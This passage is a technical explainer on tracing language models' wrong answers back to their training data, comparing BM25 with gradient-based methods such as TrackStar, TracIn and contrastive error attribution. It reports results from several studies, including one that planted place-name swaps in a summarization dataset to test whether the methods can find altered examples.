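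Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model on C4, a 160-billion-token collection of web text. Their method, TrackStar, scores a training text by the cosine similarity between its loss gradient and the query's, after a correction for curvature. They used 5,415 factual prompts, such as "Carleton College is located in the following country:", and attributed the reference answer even when the model answered differently.

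Both studies compared their methods with BM25, a search formula that scores a text by the words it shares with the query and gives rare words more weight. BM25 doesn't use the language model. The table shows the mean reciprocal rank, which is 1 if a text that states the fact always comes first, and 0.5 if the first such text always comes second.

| Study | Texts to search | BM25 | Gradient method |
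|---|---|---|---|
| Akyürek and colleagues, real facts | Several hundred per query | 0.78 | 0.49 (TracIn, fine-tuning checkpoints) or 0.62 (pre-training checkpoints) |
| Akyürek and colleagues, invented facts | Several hundred per query | 0.88 | 1.00 (TracIn) |
| Chang and colleagues, Wikipedia | 19.6 million sentences | 0.59 | 0.37 (TrackStar) |
| Chang and colleagues, C4 | 365 million passages | 0.69 | 0.34 (TrackStar) |

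The 2022 figures for TracIn are upper bounds, because the short list always included every correct sentence. TracIn outperformed BM25 on the invented facts. These facts were about made-up entities and were worded in varied ways, so BM25 had fewer shared words to match and the model couldn't have known the facts already.

BM25 is better at finding texts that state a fact, but those texts aren't necessarily the ones that affect the model most. To measure the effect, Chang and colleagues took one extra training step on a single retrieved text and recorded the change in the probability of the reference answer. For Wikipedia sentences, they also split the results by whether the model had answered correctly:

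| Source of the sentences | Reciprocal rank, model right | Reciprocal rank, model wrong | Change in probability, model right | Change in probability, model wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.591 | 0.593 | +0.30% | +0.66% |
| TrackStar | 0.358 | 0.379 | +0.69% | +1.42% |
| Sentences known to state the fact | – | – | +0.32% | +1.10% |

TrackStar's sentences had more effect than sentences that state the fact. All three sources had a larger effect when the model was wrong, including BM25, which doesn't use the model's answer. Chang and colleagues infer that the retrieved sentences aren't better for wrong answers, and that the reference answer's probability has more room to rise. A rise in the probability of "Canberra" also doesn't establish that the probability of "Sydney" falls, since the increase could come at the expense of any other continuation.

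They also tested whether another function of the answer's probability works better than the loss. With the gradients rescaled token by token, the loss and the log-odds gave almost the same reciprocal rank (0.295 and 0.293), as the earlier derivation predicts. The raw logit did slightly worse, at 0.288, and the sentences it retrieved had less effect on the model.

How the tokens are combined matters far more. TRAK as published computes its factor of $1-p_i$ once per text, from the average probability of the tokens, so predictable words can outweigh the rest. Applying the factor to each text instead of each token reduced the reciprocal rank from 0.122 to 0.001.

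### What lies behind the wrong answers

Chang and colleagues also attributed the generated answer for the 1,592 prompts that their model got wrong, which they consider useful for debugging. For 28.5% of these answers, the top ten proponents included a passage that supported the "wrong" answer. Many of the answers turned out to be right. The model called Ricky Gervais an actor when the reference was "comedian", and placed Victoria Park in the United Kingdom when the reference was "Australia", though both countries have one. When Chang and colleagues prepared a public collection of wrong answers, they removed the ambiguous prompts and the answers that didn't fit the template, which reduced 1,593 cases to 966. It is therefore even more important to check the reference before tracing an error than to check a photo's label.

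Most proponents of the wrong answers matched the prompt or the answer only partly, which suggests that the model was guessing. When asked for the language of "Présent", it answered "English" instead of "French". One of the top proponents was a web page that says "Sorry, this entry is only available in English and All Languages" over and over. This page makes "English" more likely after a mention of languages, but it contains nothing false and nothing about "Présent". Deleting it would probably do little to teach the model the right answer.

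A simpler way to trace a generated answer is to look for its exact words. *OLMoTrace* (2025) searches the several trillion tokens of the OLMo models' training text in real time and shows the documents that contain the same passages as the model's response. This helps users check where a claim might come from, and it needs no reference answer. But a verbatim match doesn't show that the document influenced the model. The search can also miss the source of a guess like "English", because the document that led the model to that guess may not contain the claim.

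### Subtracting the corrected answer

Ladhak and colleagues attribute both answers and subtract. With $S(x, a; z)$ for the influence score of training example $z$ on the loss of answer $a$ to prompt $x$, their contrastive score is

$$S^c(z) = S(x, \hat{y}; z) - S(x, y; z)$$

where $\hat{y}$ is the model's erroneous output and $y$ is a corrected version. This is the score for the margin, applied to whole texts. A high score means that the training example favoured the error over the correction. To keep the two texts close, a person edits the model's output and changes only what is wrong.

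The full contrastive error attribution method avoids computing a gradient for every training example. It trains two copies of the same saved model for a few steps, one towards the corrected outputs and the other towards the erroneous outputs. Each training example's score is its loss under the first copy minus its loss under the second, so the examples that the error-trained copy fits better rank highest. For a single small step, this score is the TracIn score for the margin at one checkpoint, up to a factor of the step size. The method then trains a classifier to tell the 500 highest-scoring examples from the 500 lowest, and uses it to rank the whole training set.

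To test the method against a known cause, they planted errors in XSum, a dataset of news articles with one-sentence summaries. They chose four pairs of places. For each pair, they found the examples where the first place appeared in both the article and the summary, and in half of them replaced it in the summary with the second. For instance, an article about England's footballers got a summary saying that China had reached the quarter-finals of the Women's World Cup. They then trained a summarization model, BART-base, on the altered data. For each swap, they picked five of the model's summaries that contained it and corrected them by restoring the original name.

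The table gives the area under the precision-recall curve as a percentage. A method that ranks all the altered examples first scores 100, and a random ranking scores about 1.

| Swap | Altered examples | BM25 | TracIn | Contrastive error attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| England to China | 2,383 | 31.7 | 5.7 | 94.1 |
| Wales to Scotland | 1,881 | 7.7 | 2.7 | 90.3 |
| Australia to France | 722 | 9.6 | 2.4 | 91.7 |
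| London to Belfast | 1,234 | 2.7 | 2.1 | 96.4 |

The full method differs from TracIn in three ways, so the table alone doesn't show how much the subtraction contributes. Ladhak and colleagues tested this for London and Belfast by removing one part at a time. Removing the classifier lowered the score from 96.4 to 86.5, while removing the subtraction instead lowered it to 17.7. Adding both to plain TracIn raised the score from 2.1 to 86.8. This is probably because the loss on a whole summary reflects its topic and phrasing as well as the wrong name, and the subtraction removes most of that. The ablation doesn't include tracing the corrected summary alone, so it doesn't compare tracing the reference answer with tracing the generated one.

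The planted errors suit the method unusually well, because the correction reverses exactly the change that caused the error. Two tests on real data are more demanding. In the first, a larger BART model summarized New York Times articles, and an automatic check found that 18.1% of its summaries named a person who didn't appear in the article. Ladhak and colleagues corrected 20 such summaries, traced them, removed the top-ranked training examples and retrained:

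| Method | Invented names after removing 20,000 examples | After removing 50,000 |
|---|---|---|
| TracIn | 17.2% | 17.9% |
| BM25 | 16.0% | 14.8% |
| Contrastive error attribution | 11.9% | 5.2% |

Removing the 23,000 training examples that failed the same automatic check gave 7.1%. The improvement to 5.2% was larger, but it came with a drop in ROUGE-L, a measure of overlap with human-written summaries, from 44.5 to 42.5. TracIn's removals show that deleting 50,000 examples isn't enough by itself to fix the problem.

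The second test used only five corrected outputs and E2E, a dataset of restaurant descriptions written from structured facts. The method reduced the rate of factual errors from 6.1% to 2.8%. TracIn reduced it to 5.1%, and removing every example that hand-written rules identified as faulty reduced it to 1.4%. These results are direct evidence that the whole method repairs errors, but weaker evidence for the subtraction itself, since only the London and Belfast ablation separates it from the other two changes.

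### When the right answer alone is enough

Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, compare ranking training data by the correct sentence alone with ranking it by the difference between the correct sentence and an incorrect one. They trained GPT-2-type models on 68 million to 5.6 billion tokens, with and without the sentences that contain either one of four grammatical patterns or a particular fact, such as that Warsaw is the capital of Poland. They used only the queries that the full model got right and the filtered model got wrong, so that the removed sentences must have made the difference.

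The removal worked well for most of the grammar. For reflexives, the largest full model preferred the correct sentence in 75.0% of pairs, while the filtered model did so in 49.9%, which is no better than chance. The facts were harder to remove, and only 52 facts for one corpus and 261 for the other passed the test.

The next table gives the share of the top ten training sentences that had the property when sentences were ranked by the difference. Each share is the best result from three approximations to influence functions. The last column compares these results with ranking by the correct sentence alone.

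| Property | Correct and incorrect sentence | Top ten with the property | Correct sentence alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| "There" with a quantifier | "There are few cars" / "There are all cars" | Up to 86% | Similar |
| Question word order | "Which girls ran?" / "Which ran girls?" | Up to 51% | Similar |
| Words that need a negative | "I'm not playing anymore" / "I'm playing anymore" | Up to 51% | Insufficient |
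| Reflexives | "The boy hurt himself" / "The boy hurt herself" | Up to 30% | Insufficient |
| Facts | "Paris is in France" / "Paris is in Germany" | Up to 35% or 26%, depending on the corpus | Similar |

Sindlinger and colleagues call the contrast essential where the correct sentence alone was insufficient. A plausible explanation is that a sentence like "The boy hurt himself" resembles many training sentences that have nothing to do with agreement between "boy" and "himself", and the subtraction discounts them. For the facts, rankings were similar with or without the contrast.

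Subtraction can also discard useful information, as happens with BM25. For the pair about Paris, the shared words cancel and only "France" and "Germany" remain, so a sentence that mentions only France scores about as well as one that mentions both Paris and France. BM25 did considerably better on facts when it used the correct sentence alone. For reflexives, though, the single remaining word was enough, and every sentence in BM25's top ten had the property.

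Sindlinger and colleagues normalize each query gradient to length 1 before subtracting, so their score is a difference of two cosines, which isn't exactly the score for the margin. The shared words don't cancel completely because the two gradients are divided by different lengths.

A larger limitation for explaining errors is that the full model answered all of these queries correctly, so the incorrect sentence was one it had rejected rather than generated. The experiment supports using the difference to isolate what distinguishes two answers, but it did not test whether this works as well when the model prefers the wrong one. It also used one random seed per model, and the models are very small by current standards.

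### Explaining the wrong answer and repairing it

As with the cat photo, explaining why the model wrote "Sydney" requires a target that includes the answer it gave. If the answer is little more than the disputed word, the generated answer alone may be enough. For a longer answer, it is better to subtract a minimally corrected version, or at least to sum the loss over only the disputed words. If no correction is available, one could subtract another answer to which the model assigns high probability, much as an app can compare a photo's two most probable classes. None of these studies tests whether people understand wrong answers better when they see the training texts found this way.

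Users also shouldn't be told that an explanation will find a source for the claim. When Sindlinger and colleagues examined the top ten sentences for facts in their Wikipedia model, 66% mentioned only one of the two names, and 19% mentioned both. Partial matches were also behind the 8-billion-parameter model's wrong answers. But Chang and colleagues found that influential texts state the fact more often as models grow and train for longer, so the share mentioning both names may be higher in today's much larger models.

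To repair the answer, a developer first needs to know whether the training data contains the fact. Word search is better for this. In C4, BM25 placed a passage supporting the reference answer in its top ten for 84.5% of the facts, compared with 51.5% for TrackStar. If a search for "Canberra" and "capital" finds nothing relevant, the developer should add texts that state the fact, as with the missing hospital records.

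If the training data contains the fact and the model still prefers "Sydney", the contrast between the wrong answer and the right one is the best-supported target for attribution, given the results on invented names and restaurant descriptions. Ladhak and colleagues caution that their approach assumes faulty data. If the error comes from a misleading pattern in accurate texts, it's unclear whether removing examples would help.

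Removing a few examples may also change little when many texts support the same answer. Sindlinger and colleagues deleted every sentence that contained both names in a fact, along with many that contained only one. Accuracy on those facts fell only from 18.8% to 15.1% for one corpus and from 20.5% to 17.3% for the other. A wrong association between Australia's capital and Sydney could be just as hard to delete. If so, adding clear statements of the right answer is more promising.
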